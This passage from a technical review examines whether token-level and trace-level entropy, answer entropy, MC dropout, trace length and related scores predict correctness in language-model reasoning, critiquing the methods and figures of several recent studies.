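If a model can write four traces, each with a probability of 0.25, the ordinary entropy over traces is 1.386 nats however many are correct. Effective entropy is 1.386 nats if all four are correct and 0.347 if only one is. But it is zero both for a model that is always wrong and for one that always writes the same correct trace, so it doesn't measure accuracy. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that it combines the probability of being correct with the diversity of correct solutions. Effective entropy also tends to be higher when correct traces are long, because longer texts have lower probabilities.

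They argue that rewarding ordinary entropy during training will mostly lead to errors, because incorrect traces vastly outnumber correct ones. But a trained model gives almost no probability to most possible traces, so the number of traces alone doesn't show where extra randomness will lead. In their experiments, rewarding ordinary entropy barely raised average accuracy, by 0.3 points on both the 1.5B and the 7B model. Rewarding effective entropy raised it by 2.2 points on both, and this gain was similar across three training runs at each size.

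They also checked whether the correct solutions became more varied. On 441 MATH-500 problems, they took eight correct solutions per problem from each model and grouped them by strategy. The model trained with effective entropy used an average of 2.68 strategies per problem, compared with 2.31 for the model with ordinary training.

This criticism applies most strongly to methods that reward uncertainty directly. It applies less to training on the highest-entropy fifth of tokens, because the answer checker still determines which tokens become more likely. Effective entropy doesn't locate decisive tokens either. Its training signal gives every token in a correct trace the same weight, and Fu and colleagues note that this can't identify which tokens caused it to succeed.

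## Does uncertainty over a whole trace predict the final answer?

Scores at single tokens have been poor predictors so far, but a trace has hundreds or thousands of tokens, and many weak signals can add up to a strong one. Suppose the score at each token averages 0.05 standard deviations higher in traces that end in a wrong answer. If scores are normally distributed, one token separates wrong traces from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.51. Averaging the scores of 400 independent tokens would raise it to 0.76. Real tokens aren't independent, so the gain is smaller.

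Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tracked the running average of token probabilities in Llama-3.1-8B's solutions to GSM8K problems. The average was almost the same at first for right and wrong solutions, then tended to rise in the right ones and fall in the wrong ones.

Unfortunately, averaging amplifies any consistent difference between traces, including the difference between easy and hard problems.

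### Ways to combine token scores

The simplest summary is the mean. For probabilities, the geometric mean responds more to a few improbable tokens than the arithmetic mean does. If 99 tokens have a probability of 1 and one has a probability of 0.01, the arithmetic mean is 0.990 and the geometric mean is 0.955.

A short stretch of high uncertainty may barely change the mean over a long trace. Window methods instead score a trace by the run of tokens with the lowest average confidence or the highest average entropy. DeepConf, by Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), uses local confidence to discard weak traces during or after sampling. It mainly aims to improve answers drawn from many samples, so its results also depend on how it combines the remaining traces.

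Other summaries use the order of the scores. The slope of a straight line fitted to the scores shows whether uncertainty rises or falls, and $r^2$ shows how closely the scores follow that line. The three hypothetical traces below have the same mean entropy.

| Entropy at four steps | Mean | Worst two steps | Slope per step | $r^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.20 | 1.00 |
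| 1.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.24 | 0.60 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

Researchers can combine scores other than entropy in the same ways. TokUR, by Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), makes small random low-rank changes to the model's weights, measures the resulting uncertainty at each token of a fixed response, and aggregates it over the response. This method is closer to MC dropout than to plain entropy because it needs several versions of the model.

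### Uncertainty trace profiles

The strongest evidence for trace-level scores comes from Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*. They had five models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, write one solution to each problem in GSM8K and in ProntoQA, a set of small logic puzzles. At every token they computed three scores:

- the entropy of the next-token distribution;
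- $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the token the model chose, which is highest when $p$ is 0.5;
- the squared length of the gradient of $p$ with respect to all the model's parameters, which estimates how much $p$ would vary if the parameters varied slightly. This is their measure of epistemic uncertainty.

They also computed each score for the model's final answer, as predicted from each point in the trace, which gives six series per trace. They summarised each series by its mean over the first quarter, the middle half and the last quarter, plus its slope and $r^2$. They then trained a logistic regression on these 30 features to predict whether the answer was right, and tested it on traces it hadn't seen.

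The table compares its AUROC with that of Self-Certainty, an existing score based on how far each next-token distribution is from uniform.

| Model | GSM8K, profile | GSM8K, Self-Certainty | ProntoQA, profile | ProntoQA, Self-Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.783 | 0.491 | 0.799 | 0.566 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 0.758 | 0.566 | 0.550 | 0.549 |
| Qwen2.5 (0.5B) | 0.807 | 0.689 | 0.519 | 0.565 |
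| DeepSeek-R1-Distill (1.5B) | 0.786 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 0.615 |
| Qwen3 (0.6B) | 0.727 | 0.728 | 0.657 | 0.611 |

These results are good on GSM8K, but on ProntoQA the profile is close to chance for two of the five models. The comparison with Self-Certainty also favours the profile, because the profile's classifier was trained on labelled traces from the same model and dataset, while Self-Certainty uses no labels. Circuit-Based Reasoning Verification is a fairer comparison because it also trains a classifier, using the model's internal computations. With Llama 3.1 on GSM8K, it scored 0.702 and the profile scored 0.783.

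The trace's five entropy features achieve most of the predictive performance without the more elaborate scores. On their own, they gave an AUROC between 0.684 and 0.788 on GSM8K. The gradient score did better than entropy for three of the five models on GSM8K but worse for all five on ProntoQA, so these experiments give no general reason to prefer an epistemic score.

Grünefeld and colleagues also report an AUROC of up to 0.801 from only the first 300 tokens, but on GSM8K those tokens are often the entire solution for models that answer without a long thinking phase. *Explore Briefly, Then Decide* (Bin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured average lengths of 242 to 312 tokens for three such models. The same AUROC would be much stronger evidence that uncertainty gives an early warning of a wrong answer if the traces were 10,000 tokens long.

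Because there is only one trace per problem, AUROCs near 0.8 could also come largely or entirely from problem difficulty. Bulut got an AUROC of 0.873 from difficulty alone on another set of solutions.

### What does a good trace look like?

Several groups have studied how uncertainty changes over a correct trace, and most agree that it falls. Grünefeld and colleagues found that incorrect traces had higher entropy throughout and a smaller decline. Their discussion instead associates a steeper slope with wrong answers, but their detailed comparison of features supports the steeper decline in correct traces.

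In *InfoDensity*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in solutions from ProcessBench, where experts had marked the first wrong step. They used five models to compute the entropy of each step in these existing solutions. On average, entropy fell further in correct solutions and ended lower. They had excluded the last step, which usually just states the answer, so the difference doesn't come from confident phrases such as "Therefore, the answer is".

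They also tested whether the change in entropy at a single step identified the first error. Its AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.53, which is about chance. The same quantity separates the average curves of correct and incorrect solutions, but it doesn't help locate a mistake. The average curves also don't show how well entropy classifies individual solutions.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ERR+*, say that entropy drops more often and by larger amounts from one token to the next in correct traces. Their main evidence is a plot of smoothed running averages, pooled over AIME 2024 problems, in which entropy declines more for correct traces. The plot supports the claim that entropy falls overall, but it can't show the individual drops because a running average smooths them away.

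Adding up the drops measures something quite different from an overall fall. For a trace whose entropy starts at $H_1$ and ends at $H_T$,

$$\text{total drops}-\text{total rises}=H_1-H_T .$$

The right-hand side is at most a few nats, while the totals over thousands of tokens can be far larger. A trace with large total drops must therefore have almost equally large total rises. Jiang and colleagues measured a ratio of about 1 between the two throughout training. Their score therefore favours entropy that goes up and down a lot. For example, entropies of 0.8, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 have total drops of 1.4, while a steady fall from 0.8 to 0.1 has total drops of only 0.7.

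*Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Gwak, Son and Kim, 2025) seems to conflict with that finding. The hypothesis, from linguistics, is that good communication spreads information evenly. Gwak and colleagues averaged entropy over each step of a trace and counted sharp jumps between steps. On hard problems, traces with fewer jumps were more often correct. The two findings are compatible if entropy varies widely between the tokens within each step but its average changes smoothly from step to step.

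They also found that correct traces had a higher variance, which they interpret as good reasoning being even locally but uneven globally. A simpler interpretation is that high variance and few jumps may both identify traces that decline without a large spike. Before taking the variance, they rescale each trace so that its lowest step is 0 and its highest is 1. A flat trace of 50 steps with one spike then has a variance of only 0.02, compared with 0.09 for a trace that falls steadily.

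Bin and colleagues found the clearest exception to the falling pattern. They tracked the running average of token entropy in correct GSM8K solutions. In models that answer briefly, this average rose at the start, then fell or levelled off. In Qwen3-8B with thinking turned on, it kept rising to the end, even though the model often reached the right answer early and then continued to check it. A rule that treats falling entropy as a sign of correctness would therefore rate many of these correct traces as unreliable.

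Findings on linearity also conflict. Grünefeld and colleagues found that correct traces followed a straight line more closely than incorrect ones in Llama 3.1, but less closely in the reasoning models. Overall, the best-supported conclusion is that entropy tends to be lower and to fall further in correct traces, with exceptions that depend on the model and how it was trained.

### Does uncertainty about the answer fall at every step?

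*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (Zhao, 2026) measures answer entropy instead of next-token entropy. After each step of a trace, Zhao sampled five short completions and computed the entropy of their final answers. A trace counts as monotone if this entropy never rises by more than 0.01 nats from one step to the next.

In a pilot with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 300 GSM8K problems, 68.8% of the monotone traces were correct, compared with 46.8% of the others. The total fall in entropy from start to finish didn't predict correctness. In some traces, the model quickly became certain of a wrong answer, so the total fall was large.

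The pilot is a poor guide to the size of the effect. Overall accuracy was 63% in the pilot but about 90% when Zhao ran the same model on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems. That difference is far too large to come from the choice of 300 problems. Three repetitions of the pilot with other random seeds also had higher accuracy, and the accuracy gap between monotone and other traces shrank from 21.9 points to an average of 9.1. The gap was 11.5 points in the full run and 33.3 points on MATH-500.

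Counting the rises in each trace gives a finer score. On MATH-500, accuracy was 63.7% for traces with no rises, 43.4% with one, 24.2% with two and 9.7% with three or more. Zhao's published counts imply an AUROC of about 0.72 on MATH-500 and 0.65 on GSM8K.

Part of this probably comes from sampling noise. If a model is evenly split between two answers at two successive steps, the true entropy is the same at both, but estimates from five samples per step will show a rise about a quarter of the time. If the model always gives the same answer, the estimates will never rise. Traces that stay uncertain for many steps therefore show more rises by chance, and the number of rises partly measures how long the model remained uncertain.

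Uncertainty also has more chances to rise in a long trace. In the pilot, preferring shorter traces worked about as well as preferring monotone ones over the full range of thresholds, although monotone traces did better at the threshold Zhao emphasises. Zhao controlled for length and for how often three separate attempts at the problem agreed, which is a rough measure of difficulty. Monotone traces still had 2.4 times the odds of being correct. This is decent evidence that the shape helps predict correctness beyond length and difficulty, but Zhao ran these controls only on the unusual pilot data.

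### Dropout and self-verification on mathematics questions

Ma and colleagues compared several ways to turn uncertainty into a stated probability that an answer is right. They used five models and three sets of arithmetic word problems: GSM8K, a harder variant called GSMHard, and the simpler SVAMP. The methods were:

- the average probability of the tokens, over either the whole response or the answer tokens only;
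- self-verification, which asks the model whether its answer is true or false and uses the probabilities of the two replies;
- MC dropout, with confidence set to 1 minus the dropout mutual information at the answer tokens, and to zero if that is negative.

For MC dropout, they kept the written reasoning fixed and measured disagreement only about the final answer. The table gives expected calibration error for three of the models. This is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence, so lower is better.

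| Model and dataset | Accuracy | Whole response | Answer tokens | Self-verification | MC dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 0.824 | 0.053 | 0.166 | 0.097 | 0.149 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | 0.350 | 0.457 | 0.622 | 0.333 | 0.152 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, GSM8K | 0.650 | 0.253 | 0.304 | 0.315 | 0.168 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, GSMHard | 0.320 | 0.588 | 0.637 | 0.634 | 0.102 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 0.958 | 0.006 | 0.042 | 0.035 | 0.043 |
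| Qwen3-8B, GSMHard | 0.810 | 0.144 | 0.190 | 0.183 | 0.028 |

Averaging over the whole response gave a lower error than averaging over the answer tokens in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. For Qwen3-8B, the error from the answer tokens equals the share of wrong answers (0.042 on GSM8K and 0.190 on GSMHard), as happens when a model gives nearly every answer a probability of 1, right or wrong. Once the model has written "36 − 7 =", the next number is almost certain, and any doubt about the method lies earlier in the trace.

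MC dropout had the lowest calibration error for every model on GSMHard, and beat self-verification in 10 of the 15 combinations. But calibration error is a poor measure of whether a score distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) points out that a system that gives 70% confidence to every answer has no calibration error if 70% of the answers are right.

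The tuning makes this problem worse. Ma and colleagues chose the best dropout rate from 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 using 100 labelled examples for each model and dataset. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, raising the rate from 0.10 to 0.15 increased the calibration error from 0.159 to 0.510. On GSMHard, where the model is usually wrong, raising it from 0.10 to 0.20 reduced the error from 0.308 to 0.141. A higher rate produces more disagreement and so generally lowers confidence, which improves calibration when accuracy is low. Tuning can therefore match average confidence to average accuracy without making the score any better at identifying wrong answers.

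The Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, gives a partial check because it also rewards separating right answers from wrong ones. Always stating the model's overall accuracy $a$ as the confidence gives a Brier score of $a(1-a)$. Neither MC dropout nor self-verification did well against this constant guess in the 12 combinations involving the two Llama models, DeepSeek-R1-8B and Qwen3-8B. MC dropout beat it only twice, both times narrowly and with Qwen3-8B, and self-verification beat it clearly in only one or two. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, MC dropout had a Brier score of 0.182, compared with 0.145 for the constant guess. Estimating the accuracy requires labelled examples, but so did choosing the dropout rate.

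MC dropout could still rank answers usefully, since a badly scaled score can have a good AUROC. But low calibration error doesn't show that a score ranks answers well. Ma and colleagues fitted a curve to convert the average answer-token probability into better confidence values, which cut Llama-3.1-8B's calibration error on GSMHard from 0.622 to 0.064. The curve can give two answers the same confidence but can't reverse their order, so the improvement required no new information about which answers were right.

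### Difficulty and length

Longer traces are more often wrong, so trace length can serve as an uncertainty score without access to token probabilities. Devic and colleagues tested this score on ten datasets covering medicine, science, general knowledge and other subjects. For OpenThinker2-32B, a reasoning model, shorter traces predicted correct answers with an average AUROC of 0.728, compared with 0.744 for the probability of the whole sequence. If that probability is simply the product of the token probabilities, it falls as a trace grows, so part of its success may come from length.

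They then looked at words that usually appear where entropy is high, such as "maybe" and "alternatively". Counting occurrences of the 50 words with the highest average entropy gave an AUROC of 0.738, and this count was closely correlated with length. Counting occurrences of just one word gave 0.724, although they chose the best word for each dataset after seeing the results. A sum of token entropies may therefore largely measure how long the model wrote and how often it reconsidered.

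Features other than sums can also depend on length. If entropy falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the slope is −0.003 per token in a 200-token trace and −0.0003 in a 2,000-token trace. A classifier that uses the slope per token can learn to recognise short traces without learning how uncertainty develops. A trace profile should therefore have to outperform a classifier that uses only length, but Grünefeld and colleagues compared theirs with Self-Certainty and the circuit-based method instead.

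Length helps predict correctness even among problems with the same difficulty rating. Devic and colleagues grouped 10,000 mathematics problems by difficulty levels that GPT-4o had assigned, and length still predicted correctness better than chance within each level. But problems with the same rating can differ greatly in how hard they are for a particular model. Removing those differences completely requires comparing several traces of the same problem.

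Length was a much weaker predictor before the models had reasoning training. Devic and colleagues suspected that the training method GRPO might make length predictive, because its formula penalises long wrong answers less per token. But when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a version that removes this bias, length was about as predictive as with ordinary GRPO, so the bias can't be the whole explanation.

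### Choosing between traces of the same problem

Gwak and colleagues ran the most direct test. They sampled five traces for each problem, used a score to choose one, and checked whether the chosen trace was correct more often than average. The table shows accuracy (%) on two mathematics competitions for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B.

| Trace chosen | DeepSeek, AIME 2025 | DeepSeek, HMMT 2025 | Qwen3, AIME 2025 | Qwen3, HMMT 2025 |
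|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all traces | 40 | 24 | 67 | 43 |
| Lowest entropy | 48 | 24 | 60 | 43 |
| Highest Self-Certainty | 48 | 28 | 63 | 50 |
| Fewest sharp jumps | 53 | 30 | 69 | 48 |
| Highest variance | 52 | 26 | 70 | 47 |

Choosing the trace with the lowest entropy raised DeepSeek's accuracy on AIME and lowered Qwen3's. The drop for Qwen3 was larger when there were more traces to choose from. Its accuracy on AIME was 56% with ten traces and 57% with fifteen, compared with an average of 68%. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues, who found that average entropy performed near chance within questions.

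Rules based on the shape of the trace did better. Choosing the trace with the fewest jumps and choosing the one with the highest variance both beat the average in all four columns. But on AIME's 30 problems, Qwen3's 2-point gain amounts to less than one problem. The gains also disappeared with fifteen traces per problem, where the two rules scored 66% and 65% against an average of 68%. If the rules reliably identified better traces, having more to choose from should usually help.

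Which shape was correct more often also depended on difficulty. On the easiest of five difficulty levels, the trace with the most jumps was correct 98% of the time and the one with the fewest 93%. On the hardest level, the trace with the most jumps was correct 87% of the time and the one with the fewest 89%. Gwak and colleagues suggest that easy and hard problems need different kinds of reasoning. Chance could explain differences this small, and even if they are real, a user would have to know how hard a problem is before choosing which shape to trust.

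The other studies offer much less evidence of this kind. Jiang and colleagues show one correct and one incorrect trace for a single problem, while Zhao and Devic and colleagues only adjust for estimates of difficulty. Hu and colleagues compare prefixes within problems, and their results also favour low average entropy, but only weakly.

### Stopping a trace early

Some developers use confidence or entropy to save tokens, either by stopping a trace early or by training the model to write less. DEER, a method that needs no training, ends reasoning when the model's confidence is high enough. Jiang and colleagues tested it and another early-exit method, Dynasor, on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Averaged over five benchmarks, DEER raised accuracy from 63.0% to 64.3% and cut response length by 19%, from 6,818 tokens to 5,545. Dynasor raised accuracy to 63.7% and cut length by 6%.

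The savings are useful, but most of DEER's gain in accuracy came from answering two more problems correctly on AMC 2023, a set of 40 competition problems. On science questions from the MMLU benchmark, it lost 1.3 points and used slightly more tokens than the original model.

Training on entropy can save more tokens. Bin and colleagues rewarded correct solutions for low average entropy, which shortened Qwen3-4B's responses by 71% on GSM8K and 39% on MATH-500 with little change in accuracy. *ETR* (2026) instead rewards falls in entropy from step to step, and Jiang and colleagues reward falls from token to token. They report 68.4% accuracy with 5,450 tokens for the best of four training runs, and an average accuracy of 66.1% over the four.

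Penalising high entropy can make a model less accurate. In one comparison, PEAR, which penalises high entropy during the reasoning phase, shortened Qwen3-4B's responses by 22% but lowered its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 56.7% to 33.3%. The same method slightly improved DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's average accuracy.

A stopping rule only needs to recognise when more reasoning won't change the answer, so it can succeed without predicting whether the answer is correct. Suppose that by the halfway point, 70 out of 100 traces have settled on the right answer and the other 30 on a wrong one. A rule that gives all 100 traces the same score and stops them there halves the number of tokens and keeps accuracy at 70%, even though its AUROC for predicting correctness is 0.5.

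Stopping a trace early can also raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to the confidence score. The original model averaged 12,958 tokens on AIME 2024 with a limit of 16,384, so some traces probably hit the limit before giving an answer, and any method that stops them sooner could recover a few correct answers. A model may also reach the right answer and then change it if it keeps reasoning. Showing that the confidence score matters would require comparing it with a rule that ignores confidence and stops traces at the same average length.

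## When does growing certainty accompany a confident mistake?

A reasoning trace can settle on a wrong answer, and further reasoning can then make the model more certain of it. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues study when growing certainty about the answer also means progress towards the right one. They measure answer entropy by sampling complete continuations from a prefix and counting the final answers, so their results don't directly concern next-token entropy.

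### The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption

Let $h_k$ be the prefix after $k$ steps of reasoning and $A$ the final answer. Each step changes two quantities:

$$\delta_k=H(A\mid h_{k-1})-H(A\mid h_k),\qquad g_k=\ln\frac{V(h_k)}{V(h_{k-1})}.$$

The first, $\delta_k$, is the fall in answer entropy. The second, $g_k$, is the gain in the log probability of the right answer, which is the logarithm of viability. The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption holds that steps which lower answer entropy also make the right answer more probable on average:

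$$\mathbb E[g_k\mid \delta_k>0]>0.$$

The average is over both questions and traces, so individual steps can still move the model toward a wrong answer. The assumption applies only to steps that lower entropy.

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues use a two-answer example to prove that falling entropy doesn't guarantee this gain. A three-answer example works the same way. Suppose a model solving the baker problem might answer 29 (correct), 27 (after miscalculating 3 × 12) or 43 (after adding the 7 eggs instead of subtracting them). It is equally likely to take any of three next steps, and each step favours a different answer.

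| | P(29) | P(27) | P(43) | Answer entropy | Log gain for 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.089 | – |
| Step favouring 29 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.639 | +0.693 |
| Step favouring 27 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.802 | −0.693 |
| Step favouring 43 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.802 | −0.693 |

Answer entropy falls whichever step the model takes, but only one step makes the right answer more probable. The average log gain is −0.231.

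The average probability of 29 after the step is still 0.40, because viability is a martingale. A fall in probability lowers its logarithm more than an equal rise increases it, so for any single question, the log gain averaged over all possible next steps cannot be positive. For the assumption to hold on that question, the losses have to come at steps that don't lower entropy.

When the model already favours the right answer, entropy can fall only in the cases where that answer becomes more likely. Suppose the right answer is 29, and the model gives it a probability of 0.8 and the other two answers 0.1 each. Two times in three, the next step raises the probability of 29 to 0.96, and entropy falls from 0.639 to 0.196. Otherwise, the probability of 29 drops to 0.48 and entropy rises to 1.053.

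If we swap 29 and 27 in this example, so that the model initially gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.8, every entropy stays the same. But the step that lowers entropy now cuts the probability of the right answer from 0.1 to 0.02, and the step that raises entropy increases it to 0.26. Whether falling entropy means progress depends largely on which answer the model favoured beforehand, and we can't tell from entropy whether that answer is right.

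### Testing the link in sixteen models

The researchers tested sixteen models on GSM8K, SVAMP, the algebra problems from MATH, and ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Each model wrote one trace of up to 600 tokens per question. The researchers cut each trace at regular intervals and sampled 16 continuations from each cut.

For each trace, they then calculated the correlation between answer entropy and $-\ln V$, the surprisal of the right answer, across the cuts. A positive correlation means the right answer tends to become more probable as the model becomes more certain, and a negative one means it tends to become less probable. The table gives the average correlation for some of the models. A base model has learned only to predict text, while an instruct model has had further training on instructions and good responses.

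| Model | GSM8K | SVAMP | ARC | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, base | −0.530 | 0.169 | −0.208 | −0.560 |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruct | 0.522 | 0.462 | 0.578 | 0.214 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | −0.315 | 0.335 | −0.028 | −0.393 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruct | 0.755 | 0.766 | 0.712 | 0.487 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 0.783 | 0.663 | 0.698 | 0.288 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instruct | 0.867 | 0.933 | 0.849 | 0.726 |
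| DeepSeek-R1-Distill (7B) | 0.795 | 0.593 | 0.783 | −0.775 |

Six of the models came in both base and instruct versions, and the instruct version had the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons. Fine-tuning the Gemma-2-2B base model on worked GSM8K solutions raised its correlation on GSM8K from negative to positive. Shuffling the tokens of each prefix brought the correlation close to zero in three of four models and made it slightly negative in the fourth, so the correlation depends on the trace's content and not just its length.

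This is good evidence that training can strengthen the link, but it doesn't show how. Training also makes models more accurate, and a model that already favours the right answer will tend to have a positive correlation for the reason given above. This could explain why Qwen2.5-14B reached 0.783 on GSM8K before any instruction tuning. Comparing base and instruct models on questions they solve equally often would help to show whether higher accuracy accounts for the stronger link.

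The distilled DeepSeek-R1 model is an exception, with a correlation of −0.775 on MATH, the lowest for any model on any of the four datasets. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues attribute the weak results on MATH to how hard the problems are for the models. That is plausible for small general-purpose models, but less so for this one, which specialises in reasoning and still did far worse than the 2-billion-parameter Gemma instruct model.

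The 600-token limit may be a better explanation. The researchers put every output without a readable answer into a single "null" category, which counts as an answer when they compute entropy. If all 16 continuations from an early prefix run out of tokens, answer entropy is therefore zero, just as it would be if they all gave the same answer. If eight continuations from a later prefix finish with the right answer and eight still run out, entropy rises to 0.693 while the right answer also becomes more probable. This gives a negative correlation even though the model is making progress. Reasoning models write long traces, so the limit would affect them most. Repeating the test with a higher one would show whether the limit explains the result.

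As it stands, the figure contradicts any general claim that reasoning training strengthens the link. It is also weak evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning. The paper lists this model as trained with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek made it by fine-tuning a smaller model on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and applied the reinforcement learning only to DeepSeek-R1 itself.

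The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test the assumption directly, because that would require estimating the gain at every entropy-reducing step. The correlation includes steps where entropy rises as well. They haven't derived the assumption from a training objective, and they tested only questions with identifiable right answers. They also don't know whether changing a model's entropy would improve its reasoning. Calculating the correlation requires the answer key, so it can be used to assess whether entropy has been informative on past questions, but not to check a new answer.

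### Implicit answer conditioning

By the end of a trace, the model has usually stated or implied its answer, which makes the final answer's tokens easy to predict. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) calls this implicit answer conditioning. The probability of the answer tokens therefore mostly measures whether they agree with the trace.

The chain rule for entropy shows where the uncertainty goes. If $R$ is the trace and $q$ the question,

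$$H(A\mid q)=I(A;R\mid q)+H(A\mid q,R).$$

Suppose half of a model's reasoning traces conclude that the answer is 29 and half that it is 27, and the model then writes its trace's conclusion with probability 0.99. The entropy of the answer is 0.693 nats before the trace and 0.056 nats after it. The drop of 0.637 nats comes from which trace the model sampled. An uncertainty score computed on the answer tokens is equally low whether the model writes 29 or 27.

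Welch and colleagues studied vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They tested four models with and without a prompt to reason step by step, and a fifth, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which was trained to reason without being prompted. The questions covered pet breeds (Oxford-IIIT Pet), general knowledge about pictures (OK-VQA), expert-level subjects (MMMU-Pro) and visual mathematics (MathVista).

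They measured how well each score ranks answers for rejection, using a ratio that is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect order. The table gives this ratio for the average entropy of the answer tokens in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL models, with accuracy (%) in brackets.

| Dataset | No reasoning | Prompted reasoning | Thinking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 0.735 (79.3) | 0.205 (76.2) | 0.086 (77.2) |
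| OK-VQA | 0.510 (55.9) | 0.174 (52.1) | 0.065 (56.0) |
| MMMU-Pro | 0.479 (38.1) | 0.376 (46.0) | 0.403 (56.6) |
| MathVista | 0.413 (63.6) | 0.171 (70.4) | −0.056 (80.3) |

On MathVista, the thinking model was much more accurate than the model that answered directly, but the entropy of its answer tokens ranked answers slightly worse than chance. On MMMU-Pro the ranking worsened much less, so the size of the effect depends on the task.

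To test their explanation, Welch and colleagues took 3,900 OK-VQA traces that mentioned the model's eventual answer, masked every mention, and recalculated the probability of the same answer. The ranking ratio for answer probability rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the model's 0.498 without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it to only 0.210.

This is strong evidence that repeating the answer in the trace distorts the score on OK-VQA. On MathVista, masking the answer raised the ratio from 0.115 to only 0.200, compared with 0.522 without reasoning. Welch and colleagues argue that a trace can imply its answer without stating it. A calculation such as "36 − 7" would do this.

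They also tracked the probability of the eventual answer through MathVista traces and found that it rose at nearly the same rate whether that answer was right or wrong. Some rise is expected because they chose which answer to track after seeing where the trace ended, and viability likewise tends to rise along traces that succeed. The similarity between the two rates is more informative because it means the rise in confidence does little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

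In another test, on 200 MathVista questions, the model answered, then reasoned and answered again with its earlier attempts still in its context. After one round, it gave its answer a probability close to 1. According to Welch and colleagues, the model had become more committed to its answer without becoming more accurate.

These experiments all used images, but the explanation applies to text too. It fits the earlier finding that averaging token probabilities over the whole response gave better-calibrated confidence on arithmetic problems than averaging over the answer tokens alone.

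### Confidence without looking at the image

A vision-language model can also become confident while relying less and less on the image. Raghu and Pandev (2026) call this evidence collapse in *Don't Blink*. They gave three reasoning models 300 questions from each of three benchmarks and marked the part of each image needed to answer the question. Attention to that region fell by more than half between the first token of reasoning and the last token of the answer for every model on every benchmark, and by as much as 91% in one case.

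Much of this fall could be harmless. Attention weights add up to 1 across all earlier tokens, so the image's share tends to shrink as the text grows. If a model spread its attention evenly over 500 image tokens and 100 text tokens, the image would receive 83% of it, compared with 20% if there were 2,000 text tokens. The image may also no longer be needed once the model has copied the relevant numbers into its trace. In the two Qwen models, the remaining attention on the image was more concentrated on the relevant region.

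Raghu and Pandev therefore tested whether low-entropy answers were more likely to be wrong when the model's attention to the image was low. On MMMU-Pro they were, and the difference was statistically significant for two of the three models. On MathVista there was no such difference, perhaps because the model can often finish the problem with symbols once it has read the diagram. Among the answers with the lowest entropy and the least attention to the image, error rates were 20% to 40% on MMMU-Pro and zero on MathVista, but these groups contained only two to eight answers each.

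Rejecting low-entropy answers when the model's attention to the image was low also gave mixed results. At a fixed rejection rate, this rule lowered the error rate among accepted answers in 6 of 18 tests, with effects ranging from a 1.9 percentage point decrease to an equally large increase. A developer would therefore need to know in advance which tasks require sustained attention to the image.

Entropy averaged over the whole response was a more dependable score. It was higher for wrong answers in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, and predicted errors with an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.85. These comparisons pool different questions, so question difficulty may explain much of the result. The entropy of the answer tokens alone was unreliable, as expected under implicit answer conditioning. On HallusionBench, which includes deliberately altered images, one model's answer-token entropy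 was lower for wrong answers (0.055 bits) than for right ones (0.096).

### Misleading context and evidential scores

False information in the prompt can have the same effect as a mistaken trace. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026) tested this with the epistemic score from LogTokU, which treats a model's largest logits as evidence. The researchers took 3,000 questions with supporting passages and had another model rewrite the passages to include plausible falsehoods. Three models then answered each question 15 times with no passage, 15 with the correct passage and 15 with the false one.

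They looked at questions that a model usually answered correctly without a passage but usually got wrong with the false one. With the false passage, the epistemic scores of the most confident tokens became more concentrated at low values in all three models, as if the models had more evidence for their wrong answers than for their right ones. A useful measure of ignorance should rise when a passage contradicts what the model has learned.

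In one example, Qwen2.5-7B was asked who is president of the United States. Without a passage, it began its answer with "Joe", which had a logit of 30.62. With a passage falsely stating that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, the top logit was 45.28, for the first token of "Oliver". The epistemic score, calculated from the four largest logits shown for each case, falls from 0.038 to 0.029. The probability of the top token also rises from about 0.98 to almost 1, so ordinary confidence would be just as misleading here.

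The correct passages lowered the epistemic score too, most likely because the model can copy from a passage, which makes the answer easier to predict whether or not the passage is true. Zhou, Medina and Chawla selected questions where the model had followed the false passage, so the result doesn't show how the score behaves when a model resists a false passage. But the questions they selected are the ones where a warning would be useful.

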